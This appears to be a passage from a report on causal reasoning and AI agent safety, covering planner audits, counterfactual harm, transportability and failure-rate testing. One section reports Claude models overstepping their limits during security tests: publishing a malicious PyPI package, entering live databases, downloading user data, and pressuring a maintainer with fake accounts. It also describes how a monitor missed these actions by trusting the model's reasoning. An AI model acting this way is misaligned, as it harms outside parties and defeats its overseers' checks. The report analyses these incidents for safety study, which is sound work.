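The full formula also raises the score of objects whose influence varies between environments, but an audit of single frames can't measure this. To test the procedure, Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes and a mock planner with two planted faults. It braked for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards only in sunshine. Applying the four steps to the average object of each type gives:

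| Object | Influence | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the lane | 0.76 | 0.78 | exempt |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | exempt |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The audit flags the mailbox. The billboard's average influence is low because only a third of the scenes are sunny. In those scenes its influence is probably about three times as high, enough to flag it. Overall, CADET found the planted faults with an F1 of 0.92. Flagging every object with high influence scored 0.50, because it also flagged the vehicles and pedestrians that the planner was right to brake for. The planted faults all involve stationary objects that are usually beside the road, which the relevance formula is designed to dismiss, so the 0.92 shows that the audit works for faults involving objects that the formula's physics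 can identify as irrelevant.

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, on 81 frames of real driving. Objects that the formula rated relevant had, on average, 9.5 times as much influence as those it rated irrelevant. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody had labelled which objects really mattered, so the ratio depends on the formula being right. They also report that the most influential irrelevant object in a frame moved the path as much as an average relevant one. That comparison is a little unfair because each frame has about 50 objects, and the largest of many small effects will usually be well above their average.

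Hiding the flagged objects raised the planner's average distance from the human driver's path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and its collision rate from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that these standard measures can't detect reliance on the wrong cues. But the flagged objects had little effect on this planner's path, so hiding them could hardly have changed the error. An earlier result cited by Guo and colleagues is better evidence. Removing the camera input barely changes scores on this kind of test, because the car's own speed and direction already predict most of what it will do next.

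### Why the audit needs outside knowledge

Deleting an object is an experiment on the planner that shows whether the planner relies on that object, but not whether it should. If every mailbox in the recordings stood where drivers had to brake for some other hazard, a policy that brakes for mailboxes would match the recordings as well as one that brakes for the hazard, no matter how many recordings there were.

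Comparing environments only partly solves this. Invariance methods look for relations that stay the same across environments such as sun, rain and night, assuming that only causal relations are stable. This can reveal that the billboard is a spurious cue, but the mailbox rule holds in all three environments and so looks causal. Some real causes also look spurious because their effects vary between environments. For example, a careful driver gives pedestrians more room at night. In the artificial scenes, an invariance test scored an F1 of only 0.14. The missing fact, that a mailbox can't drive into the road, has to come from outside the data, like the causal graph in the hospital example.

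If that outside knowledge is wrong, the audit will be wrong too. Suppose a pedestrian is directly in the car's path on a dark night and the detector is only 30% confident. With a type weight of 1, the relevance is at most 0.3. If the planner relies on the pedestrian more than on anything else in the scene, the score is at least 0.7. The audit would flag the pedestrian as a spurious cue, and a car that hid flagged objects from its planner would plan as if nobody were there. Guo and colleagues say that hiding flagged objects can't remove a true cause, but this follows only if the formula never gives a real hazard a low relevance. A road worker signalling from the verge could also get a low relevance, because the formula accounts only for collisions.

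The audit can also miss cues, and these errors are less visible. It exempts anything clearly in the lane, so it would never reveal that a planner brakes for the car ahead only when that car is red. It also tests one object at a time, so it would miss a cue that is spread over many objects or isn't an object, such as the colour of the sky. I would use the audit to choose frames for an engineer to examine, but not to hide objects from a moving car.

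### Removing a spurious cue

More demonstrations of the same kind barely help. When Liu and colleagues doubled theirs, the robot's overall success rose from 42% to 48%. It still reached for a distracting object in 66% of trials, down from 68%, and lifted its gripper after grasping nothing in 80%, down from 82%. They then added distractors to the wrist camera's images, wrote more specific instructions, and included relabelled recordings of random movements and failed attempts. The two failure rates fell to 20% and 24%, and overall success rose to 84%. The extra work is in collecting the additional recordings and labelling them correctly.

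Variety in the training data has to break the particular link that the policy would otherwise learn. Kim and colleagues first trained their base model extensively on altered images, but the later demonstrations still tied each task to one side. When the sides were swapped, the resulting policy succeeded 2% of the time and took the shortcut 69% of the time. A developer has to suspect a cue in order to randomise it, or else vary many features.

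Invariance methods change what the network learns from images. Kim and colleagues trained an encoder to produce the same features for a movement regardless of viewpoint, lighting or background, then trained the policy to use those features. Success with swapped sides rose to 58%, and shortcuts fell to 5%. Training the encoder took 273 GPU-hours, and adapting the policy to new tasks took 42% more resources. They warn that too much invariance can discard information the robot needs, because a background that is irrelevant to one job may matter in another.

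Gerigk and colleagues instead penalised visual features that revealed which task the robot was doing, so that the instruction became the more dependable guide. This eliminated π0's shortcuts and raised its success with swapped angles to 48%. For π0.5, the penalty worked in two of three training runs, and success at the usual angle fell from 66% to 45%. They chose the penalty's strength by testing on the swapped cases, which a developer could do only after identifying the cue.

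Wen and colleagues used a similar penalty against copycat policies, removing only the information about the previous action that wasn't needed to choose the next one. The hopping robot's reward rose from 293 to 1,086 without further help from the expert, but the method made no significant difference with image inputs. Removing an input entirely is even cruder. When Liu and colleagues removed the wrist camera, their robot reached for distractors in only 12% of trials, but its overall success dropped to 26%.

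Causal adjustment applies the hospital's formula to driving. Guo and colleagues describe CausalVAD, which sorts scenes into typical contexts and averages over them so that the planner no longer benefits from cues that merely indicate the context. The method requires retraining the planner and can adjust only for contexts it has learned to recognise. CausalVAD scores very well on the standard path measures, but those measures give little evidence of which cues a planner uses.

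Asking the expert is the most general remedy. In DAgger, the agent acts, the expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the agent trains again on those labels. A car stuck at a green light would get the label "go". With 1,000 queries, DAgger brought a simulated walking robot to 2,170 points, compared with 2,428 for the expert and 1,296 with Wen and colleagues' penalty. But De Haan and colleagues needed tens of thousands of queries on one task, and a human expert can't safely label every dangerous situation on a real road.

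*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the expert's work by having an operator take over only when a robot goes wrong. A small network learns from the takeovers to correct the main model's movements. Two hours of takeovers raised success at inserting plugs into sockets from 10% to 53%, over 30 attempts. But learning from corrections can introduce new confusion. In a simulated task, success was 95% when the small network received only the scene and the size of the main model's intended movement. When it also received the full movement, success fell to 40%, below the 57.5% of the uncorrected model. The paper notes that some researchers blame such failures on unfamiliar situations instead of causal confusion. The dispute matters little for this remedy, because the expert's labels cover the situations that the agent reaches.

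A general model that has never trained on the demonstrations can't learn their spurious links. In the same paper, GPT-6 Astra directed a simulated robot by naming target positions. The robot put a mug in a microwave in 94.8% of trials with altered camera angles and starting positions, and in 99.6% once the model's prompt included an operator's corrections. These are very strong results on one task, but neither comes from a test in which a familiar cue conflicted with the instruction. The approach is also too slow for fine, continuous movements, so developers still need a policy trained on demonstrations for those, and a way to check what it learned.

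## Judging whether weak causal reasoning is a safety risk

An agent can do badly on causal tests and still be safe to use, because the damage it can do also depends on its job and on who is watching it. The case for treating weak causal reasoning as a safety risk has five premises:

1. In use, the agent will meet changes that its training did not cover.
2. Acting well after those changes takes causal knowledge.
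3. The agent lacks that knowledge.
4. The resulting errors do serious harm.
5. Nothing else catches the errors in time.

All five premises must be true of the same change. When transfers brought sicker patients to the invented hospital, the first premise was true but the second was false, because treating everyone was still the right policy. Anyone defending a deployment can therefore check each expected change for a false premise.

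### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is hard to deny in most high-stakes settings. Kern and colleagues point out that a system can even cause the change. If it times traffic lights to reduce congestion, drivers will pick new routes, and traffic will no longer follow the patterns the system learned. The premise is weakest for a system like a robot that welds the same part all day behind a fence.

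The adaptation theorems support the second premise, but only for an agent that must act well immediately after a wide range of changes. Pearl accepts it more broadly, because on his ladder of causation, observation alone can't determine what a new action would do. Kern and colleagues call causal reasoning necessary but not sufficient for reliable decisions, and mandatory where decisions affect safety, health or legal outcomes. They also think it can backfire when the assumptions are speculative. For example, a marketing system built on the false assumption that every confounder is accounted for may attribute seasonal sales to a promotion and give managers undue confidence in the result.

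Whether the third premise is true depends on the agent. Pearl doubted in 2023 that ChatGPT could apply a causal lesson from one problem to another, but the best agents in ACED now find a working fix in about half of the cases. The last two premises are mostly about the agent's surroundings. Judging the fourth also requires saying what harm is, and counting bad outcomes leaves out something doctors care about.

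### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. For 100 patients, the results are:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
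| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Of 100 patients given treatment 1, 60 are cured and half of the other 40 recover by themselves. The 20 who die would have died anyway. With treatment 2, 20 patients also die, but the treatment kills them whether or not they were going to recover, so 10 of them would have lived without it. Doctors prefer treatment 1, but an agent that looks only at survival rates can't tell the two apart.

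Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, here giving no treatment:

expected harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − utility actually received)

If surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Expected benefit uses the same formula with the two utilities swapped, which gives 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept causing one more death if it also prevents one more. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract λ × harm from the utility, where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. With any positive λ, the agent chooses treatment 1.

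They then prove a result about "factual" objectives, which are scores that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The result applies when the person's utility depends enough on the outcome and the agent has at least two alternatives to the default. For every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a top-scoring policy strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains fully in the new conditions. An agent that can't reason counterfactually can pursue only factual objectives, so no choice of reward rules out strictly harmful policies under every such change. The same is true of human feedback if the agent learns it as a factual objective. Maximizing the objective with the λ penalty never leads to a strictly harmful policy.

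The result shows only that a bad change exists, not that one is likely. If the agent already maximises the patient's own expected utility, a strictly harmful action can only tie with a less harmful one in expected utility, as treatment 2 ties with treatment 1, so choosing it causes no more deaths overall.

Other objectives can lead to worse choices. Suppose a change makes untreated patients' symptoms vary widely, and the drug reduces that variation. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that penalises variation will then choose a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the dose with the best average effect.

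Their method also makes a practical difference. Using a model fitted to trials of the drug aripiprazole, they found that 19.3 mg a day had the best average effect, but that a somewhat lower dose would cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%.

### Objections to this definition of harm

Even a perfect trial can't measure this kind of harm. For either treatment, it would show 80% survival with treatment and 50% without, which is consistent with harm to anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100. The figures of 0 and 10 come from the description of how the treatments work. Richens and colleagues assume a known causal model with no hidden common causes. If the model is unknown, they can still calculate an upper limit on harm, but here the limit would be the same for both treatments.

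The answer also depends on the default. Refusing to give anyone treatment 1 does no harm if the default is no treatment, but it harms 30 patients in 100 if the default is treatment 1. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a drug, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent decision. That is sensible, but somebody still has to choose the default, and a developer will prefer the one that makes its agent look harmless.

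Some cases give strange results whatever the default. Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's records moments before a second agent would have deleted them. The hospital would have lost the records even if the first agent had done nothing, so by this comparison the first agent did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that philosophers face the same puzzles when defining causation, and offer a more complicated measure that accounts for the path from action to outcome. A rival definition counts an action as harmful if it leaves someone below a set level of well-being and a different action would have left them better off. Richens and colleagues object that this definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for large models.

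Avoiding harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose an improved treatment 2 cured 85% of patients and killed 15%, and half of those it killed, 7.5 in 100 patients, would otherwise have lived. With λ = 1, treatment 2 scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, less than treatment 1's 0.8, so the agent picks treatment 1 and five more patients in 100 die. A doctor committed to "first, do no harm" might accept that, but a patient who only wants to survive would not.

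These are good reasons not to treat the harm score as a measurement. The example still shows that an average can hide people whom an agent made worse off, so a hospital should ask about them before it accepts a survival rate as proof of safety.

### Can a good record replace causal insight?

Many people judge a system by its results. Waymo defends its driverless cars largely by comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. This view has causal support, because putting an agent in charge is an intervention. The agent's own record shows what happened after that intervention, whereas old hospital records show what happened under the doctors' policy. The agent's record can therefore show that its policy works even if nobody knows why.

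An agent's track record covers only the conditions in which it has worked, and can be slow to reveal a mistake. The agent that stopped prescribing the hospital's drug cut survival from 74.5% to 70%. To distinguish that drop from chance, the hospital would need data on roughly 800 patients before the change and 800 after it, and by then about 36 more people would have died.

Another reply is that an agent can run experiments or call statistical software when it doesn't know the causes. This helps when experiments are harmless or the records include the confounders.

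Models are also improving quickly, so a judgement that an agent lacks causal skill can soon be out of date. Better reasoning makes the third premise less likely to hold, but an agent that reasons well may still not know that a resistant strain arrived last night.

### The opposite worry

Knowing what an action will do is useful for any goal, including a bad one. In Richens and colleagues' formula, an agent with a negative λ gives up utility to cause more harm. It needs the same causal model as an agent with a positive λ, which avoids harm. No sensible developer would choose a negative λ, but training can instil a goal nobody intended, as happened with the CoinRun agents. An agent with such a goal does less damage if it is bad at working out how to achieve it.

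Good causal reasoning can serve a harmful action, as Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, showed during a security test. The model read that an employee of its fictional target regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It inferred that if it registered the name, the employee's computer would run whatever code the model uploaded. The inference was probably correct, but this was the real PyPI, and 15 outside machines installed the malicious package. The machines apparently belonged to security companies that scan new software. One machine leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a company's live database.

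### Why Claude models attacked real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of this and three similar incidents. Each model had to find a secret on a practice target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The tests also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

In the second incident, the test environment shut down an internal research model's target. The model checked whether the internet it could reach was real, decided it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. In the third, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but the command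 to do so didn't work, and it eventually entered someone else's machine.

Anthropic calls the misconfiguration the proximate cause and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, also treats them mainly as containment failures. This view is right about prevention, but it doesn't explain what the models did once they were outside containment.

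A related case further suggests that misconfiguration is not a full explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

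Misjudgement played a part. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly taken only about 1% of the material it saw to be signs of the real internet. So the model was able to interpret the evidence, but did so badly during the task.

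To find out whether these beliefs drove the attacks, Anthropic ran experiments of the kind that can separate cause from correlation. Researchers edited a transcript, restarted the model from that point and counted how often it went on:

| Model | What the researchers added | Went on without it | Went on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real network, such as certificates | about 45% | about 45% |
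| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | about 45% | 0% |
| Research model | A line in its own reasoning that the company was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

With the signs of a real network, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it carried on just as often. Only the flat statement stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of the replays.

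Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found an even wider gap in AISI's case. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked, the model then usually said that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope, but when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample. After they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people.

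These replays were themselves simulations, which some models may have noticed. They also began partway through an attack, so they don't show how often a model would start one. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question.

Much of the research model's behaviour probably came from misjudging its surroundings, since it always stopped when it clearly believed the company was real. Misjudgement explains little of Opus 4.7's behaviour, because that model knew the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission. For Mythos 5, recklessness seems to matter more. It acknowledged possible effects on real systems most often just after committing to its plan, and less often as the run went on, which suggests that the misjudgement was partly a result of the plan rather than its cause.

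The incidents are therefore weak evidence that these models can't reason about causes, and much better evidence that an agent can know what its action will do and go ahead anyway. A good score on a causal test shouldn't count as proof of safety. The remedy Anthropic describes is to train models on impossible tasks and reward them for stopping, not to improve their causal reasoning. In simulated versions of the security test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

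### Criteria for a particular deployment

Weak causal reasoning matters most where conditions change faster than people can run trials. A long track record is much stronger evidence of reliability when the setting is stable.

It also matters whether an error can be reversed. Engineers can often undo a bad software release within minutes, and a company may be able to restore a deleted account from a backup. But nobody can take back personal data that an agent has already downloaded, or revive a patient who has died.

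Hidden errors are more dangerous than those that show immediately. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An automated monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about half of the actions.

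Someone must also have enough time and authority to step in, and a control that works. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how staff contained the agents within about an hour of discovering the problem. The agent also needs a way to stop. When Anthropic gave the research model a working command for abandoning an impossible task, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

A rough calculation can show which of these to improve first. Suppose the hospital expects two resistant strains a year and admits ten severe patients a week. Giving them the drug when it no longer works lowers their survival by ten percentage points. If it takes nine weeks to notice and correct the policy, the cost is

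2 × 10 × 9 × 0.10 = 18 deaths a year

An agent with better causal reasoning that avoided half of these errors would save nine lives. A lab test that cut the delay to two weeks would save 14, even with the original agent. The hospital should make the same calculation for its doctors. If they would also take nine weeks to notice, replacing them with the agent would add no deaths from this cause.

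## Deciding which test evidence still holds after a change

A hospital that tested its agent in spring will want to know in autumn whether the results still apply. It can't repeat every test after every change, and doesn't always need to, because some results still hold. To find out which ones, engineers have to state exactly what they claim about the agent, then use a causal graph to look for changes that would undermine the claim.

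### Stating the claim

A claim that an agent is reliable can be checked only if it names a hazard, a tolerable failure rate and the operating conditions in which that rate applies. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area. A neural network detects No Entry signs in camera images, and the hazard is a missing warning. Pilots also watch for the signs, so the hazard counts as minor in the safety assessment, which in aviation allows one failure per 1,000 flight hours. Other parts of the system can fail too, so the network gets only a share of the allowed failures, which comes to one in 5,000 taxi operations.

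The system takes 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, it will miss the sign in seven or more of the 12 images about once in 20,000 times. Pai therefore sets 10% as the highest acceptable miss rate per image.

Fog that doubled this rate to 20% would raise the chance of a missing warning to about 0.4%, almost 20 times the target. Misses that occur together are even worse. If the network missed 10% of signs in every image of them, perhaps because those signs were dirty, its miss rate per image would still be 10%, but the system would fail at one sign in ten. Pai recognises that successive images aren't independent and says that testing must use realistic sequences. Testers should therefore count missed signs as well as missed images.

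The choice of measure also affects which changes void a claim. Suppose the invented hospital claims that at least 75% of its patients will survive. The arrival of sicker patients would make that claim false even if the agent still made the best possible decisions. A better claim is that the agent's regret is at most one avoidable death per 100 patients. Sicker patients alone wouldn't make this claim false, but the resistant strain would, because treating everyone would then lead to five avoidable deaths per 100 patients.

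### Setting the operating conditions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency wants developers to show that their tests cover all of a learned component's operating conditions. But it gives no further guidance on how to define those conditions, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) complain that the result is often "a mere list".

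Stefani and colleagues demonstrate a more precise approach on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its conditions include a difference in altitude of up to 1,500 feet, climb and descent rates of up to 3,200 feet per minute, and up to 60 seconds until the aircraft are closest. They divide each range into intervals and look for a recorded test in every combination of intervals. They leave out about 60% of the combinations because physics makes them irrelevant to safety. For example, two aircraft far apart in altitude can't collide within a few seconds. The method then lists the combinations that no test has covered.

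This list is useful after a change because engineers can check whether the new conditions fall in a gap. But a combination counts as covered after a single test, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. The approach also suits a system with a few numerical inputs better than one used in a car or on a hospital ward. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes written operating conditions for AI systems in general, where auditors have made little use of them.

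### Cataloguing the possible changes

The next step is to draw the causal graph of the task and mark every variable or relation that could change. In the hospital's graph, transfers could change severity, new prescribing rules could change the arrow from severity to treatment, and a resistant strain could change the arrow from treatment to survival.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) made such a catalogue for programs that read scans. Its entries depend on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. To find out which, they ask whether editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. Such an edit would change a radiologist's outline of a tumour, but not a biopsy result.

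| Change | Example | Kind of shift | What happens to the old evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Older patients | Input | Still valid within the tested range |
| Prevalence | The disease becomes rarer | Input | Needs reweighting |
| Manifestation | The disease looks different in the body | Mechanism | Needs new labelled cases |
| Annotation | Experts change how they label images | Mechanism | Needs new labels |
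| Acquisition | A different scanner | Mechanism | May hold after the images are adjusted and checked |

A single change can affect some test results and not others. Suppose a program detects 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. If 50% of patients have cancer, 90% of its alarms are correct. If 10% have cancer, 50% of its alarms are correct, although the detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

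Several things can also change at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a program trained on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and a different mix of ages. Engineers can adjust the images to account for the scanners, but *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that such statistical alignment may fail if the disease also looks different in the new patients.

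### Recalculating a result for a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when researchers can carry a causal effect measured in one population over to another. They call this transportability. One of their examples is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the effect in New York is

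P*(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P*(z)

where t is the treatment, z is age and the star marks the new population. The formula keeps the trial's result for each age group and replaces only the weights.

With severity as z, the same formula gives the hospital's survival rates after the transfers, when 80% of its patients are severe:

Survival if all are treated = 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.67

Survival if none are treated = 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.58

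The drug now saves nine patients in 100 instead of seven and a half, so the claim about avoidable deaths still holds. The hospital can work this out on the day the transfers arrive, because it only has to count severe patients at admission.

To decide whether the formula applies, Pearl and Bareinboim add squares to the causal graph. A square pointing to a variable means that what determines the variable may differ between the two populations. If a variable has no square, its mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. Roughly, reweighting by severity is valid if the differences between the populations can affect survival only by changing how severely ill patients are. A square that points only to treatment doesn't matter, because do(t) deletes that arrow. A change in prescribing habits alone therefore doesn't invalidate a trial of the drug.

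Variables that the treatment changes need different weights. Suppose the hospital knows survival rates by patients' temperature on the second day, which the drug lowers. It has to weight those rates by the distribution of second-day temperatures that treatment would produce in the new population, not by temperatures at admission, so P*(z | do(t)) replaces P*(z).

The right formula can be hard to find in larger graphs, but *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds one whenever one exists. Each answer covers a single question, as *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) notes, so a formula for survival can't be assumed to work for side effects, which need a separate analysis.

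The old data must also include every kind of patient in the new population. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) states this requirement for experiments in general.

### When the treatment itself works differently

If the resistant strain arrives and the mix of patients stays the same, the formula still gives 77.5% survival when everyone is treated, but the true figure is 67.5%. No reweighting is valid, because the weights are correct and the 60% survival rate for treated severe patients no longer holds. In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagram, a square now points directly at survival.

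The hospital needs new measurements, but the graph can limit how many. If there are good biological reasons to think resistance matters only for severe patients who take the drug, the hospital has to replace just one of its four survival rates. It could estimate the new rate from a small trial, or from the ward's new records if they are complete enough for adjustment.

A better option is to measure whatever caused the change. Suppose a lab can identify the strain, and the hospital has already established that 40% of treated severe patients survive a resistant infection and 60% an ordinary one. If r is the share of severe infections that are resistant, survival among treated severe patients is

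0.60 × (1 − r) + 0.40 × r = 0.60 − 0.20r

Without the drug, 50% of severe patients survive either way, so the drug helps them on average if r is below one half. Adding the strain to the graph turns a mechanism shift into an input shift, which the hospital can handle by reweighting. This works only if someone has already measured the strain's effects.

### Predicting what the agent will do

These calculations show whether an action is still right, but not whether the agent will take it. A simple policy's actions are easy to predict. Pai notes that a trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. If such a network assesses one patient at a time, an influx of severe cases won't change what it prescribes for any given patient. An agent that plans is harder to predict because it may read about the influx and change its policy.

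*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can infer about an agent from its decisions and their results in a familiar setting, if the observer can't see the agent's internal causal model. The paper assumes that the agent chooses the best action according to its model, and that the model correctly predicts the results of each action in the familiar setting. Many different models could fit these assumptions and the observed behaviour. The agent is "weakly predictable" after a change if there is at least one action that it would reject under every one of these models.

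In a medical example from Bellot and colleagues, an agent chooses between two treatments, A and B. Suppose 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure, and among them A always works and B works half the time. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. An observer can't be sure the agent will choose A, because healthy blood pressure may only have been a sign of general fitness, which the second drug doesn't provide. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit everything the observer has seen. In one, A would now work for 80% of patients and B for 20%. In the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The observer can't tell which model the agent has.

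For a change like this, which sets a variable to a fixed value z, the observer can rule out B only if

P(success, z | do(A)) > P(success, z | do(B)) + 1 − P(z)

The left side is the lowest success rate A could have after the change. It counts only patients who already had healthy blood pressure, as if A failed for everyone else. The right side is the highest success rate B could have, as if B worked for everyone else. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out B. If 80% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure, the two sides would be 0.8 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the observer could be sure that the agent wouldn't choose B.

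Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to this kind of change only if the new condition was already common. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, even with unlimited records of past behaviour. Observations from several settings help, as does knowing part of the causal graph. The observer also needs to know the agent's goal. If the goal only roughly matches the recorded outcome, the predictions become vaguer, and if the two could be unrelated, the observer can predict nothing.

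These are worst-case limits that allow for every model consistent with the evidence, including very strange ones. Real agents may well be more predictable, but relying on that requires separate evidence. Testing the agent's response directly is usually easier. In a simulation, the hospital could tell the agent that transfers are coming and see what it prescribes.

### How the analysis goes wrong

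A wrong causal graph can produce a precise but false answer. Suppose the share of patients rated "severe" rises from 50% to 80% because the hospital adopted a new scoring form, though patients are no sicker than before. Reweighting predicts 67% survival with treatment, but the true figure is still 77.5%. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with an example in which language skills stand in for age. The skills recorded in two cities may differ because the people differ in age or because they learn languages at different ages, and each explanation requires a different formula. No one can tell which explanation is right from records that don't include age.

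The graph may also leave out something that changes. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) investigated this using 680 studies from 65 sites, where laboratories had repeated the same social science experiments. They predicted each site's results from another's, adjusting for recorded traits such as age, gender and education. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes did worse than intervals with no adjustment. Something unrecorded varied between sites, even though the experiments were carefully matched.

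They also found that, on a standardised scale, the unexplained differences between sites were usually no larger than the differences in recorded traits, so analysts can use the recorded differences to set a margin of error. This is reasonable for similar sites that differ in many small, accidental ways. It would be dangerous on the ward, because a resistant strain could arrive while the patients' recorded traits stayed the same, leaving the margin close to zero when the hospital most needed a wide one.

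Finally, the operating conditions may be too vague for anyone to tell whether they hold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that the concept itself is poorly defined, and can mean either the conditions that engineers ideally expect or the ones they can actually specify. Precise conditions can also miss the change that matters. "Adults with this infection, at most 80% of them severe" is easy to check, but it would remain true after the resistant strain arrived. The hospital needs conditions for the mechanisms as well as for the patients:

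| Vague condition | Why nobody can tell whether it holds | Condition the ward can check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those in the trial | Nobody has defined "resemble" | Adults, at most 80% of them severe on the scoring form used in the trial |
| The drug still works | The first sign of failure would be extra deaths | The lab finds resistance in fewer than 30% of severe infections each fortnight |
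| Doctors supervise the agent | Reading a weekly summary might count | A doctor approves each prescription before the first dose |

The 30% limit is set well below the 50% at which the drug stops helping severe patients on average, because two weeks' sample is small and the strain may spread further before the lab reports its results.

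## Estimating a failure rate from tests and operation

The taxiing system's share of the allowed failures was one in 5,000 operations. The number of tests needed to show that the system meets this target depends on how rare failures must be and on whether the tests resemble the conditions of use.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of cases, and each test is an independent case drawn from the conditions in which the agent will work. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, a clean record would be surprising at that failure rate, so testers can reject it as too high. The highest rate that they can't reject satisfies

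(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that an agent fails in at most one case in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the taxiing system would need 15,000. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the agent would then need about 47,000 tests in total.

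The rule is also hard for good agents to meet. An agent that fails half as often as the limit allows has a 78% chance of failing at least once in its 30,000 tests. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is still 26%.

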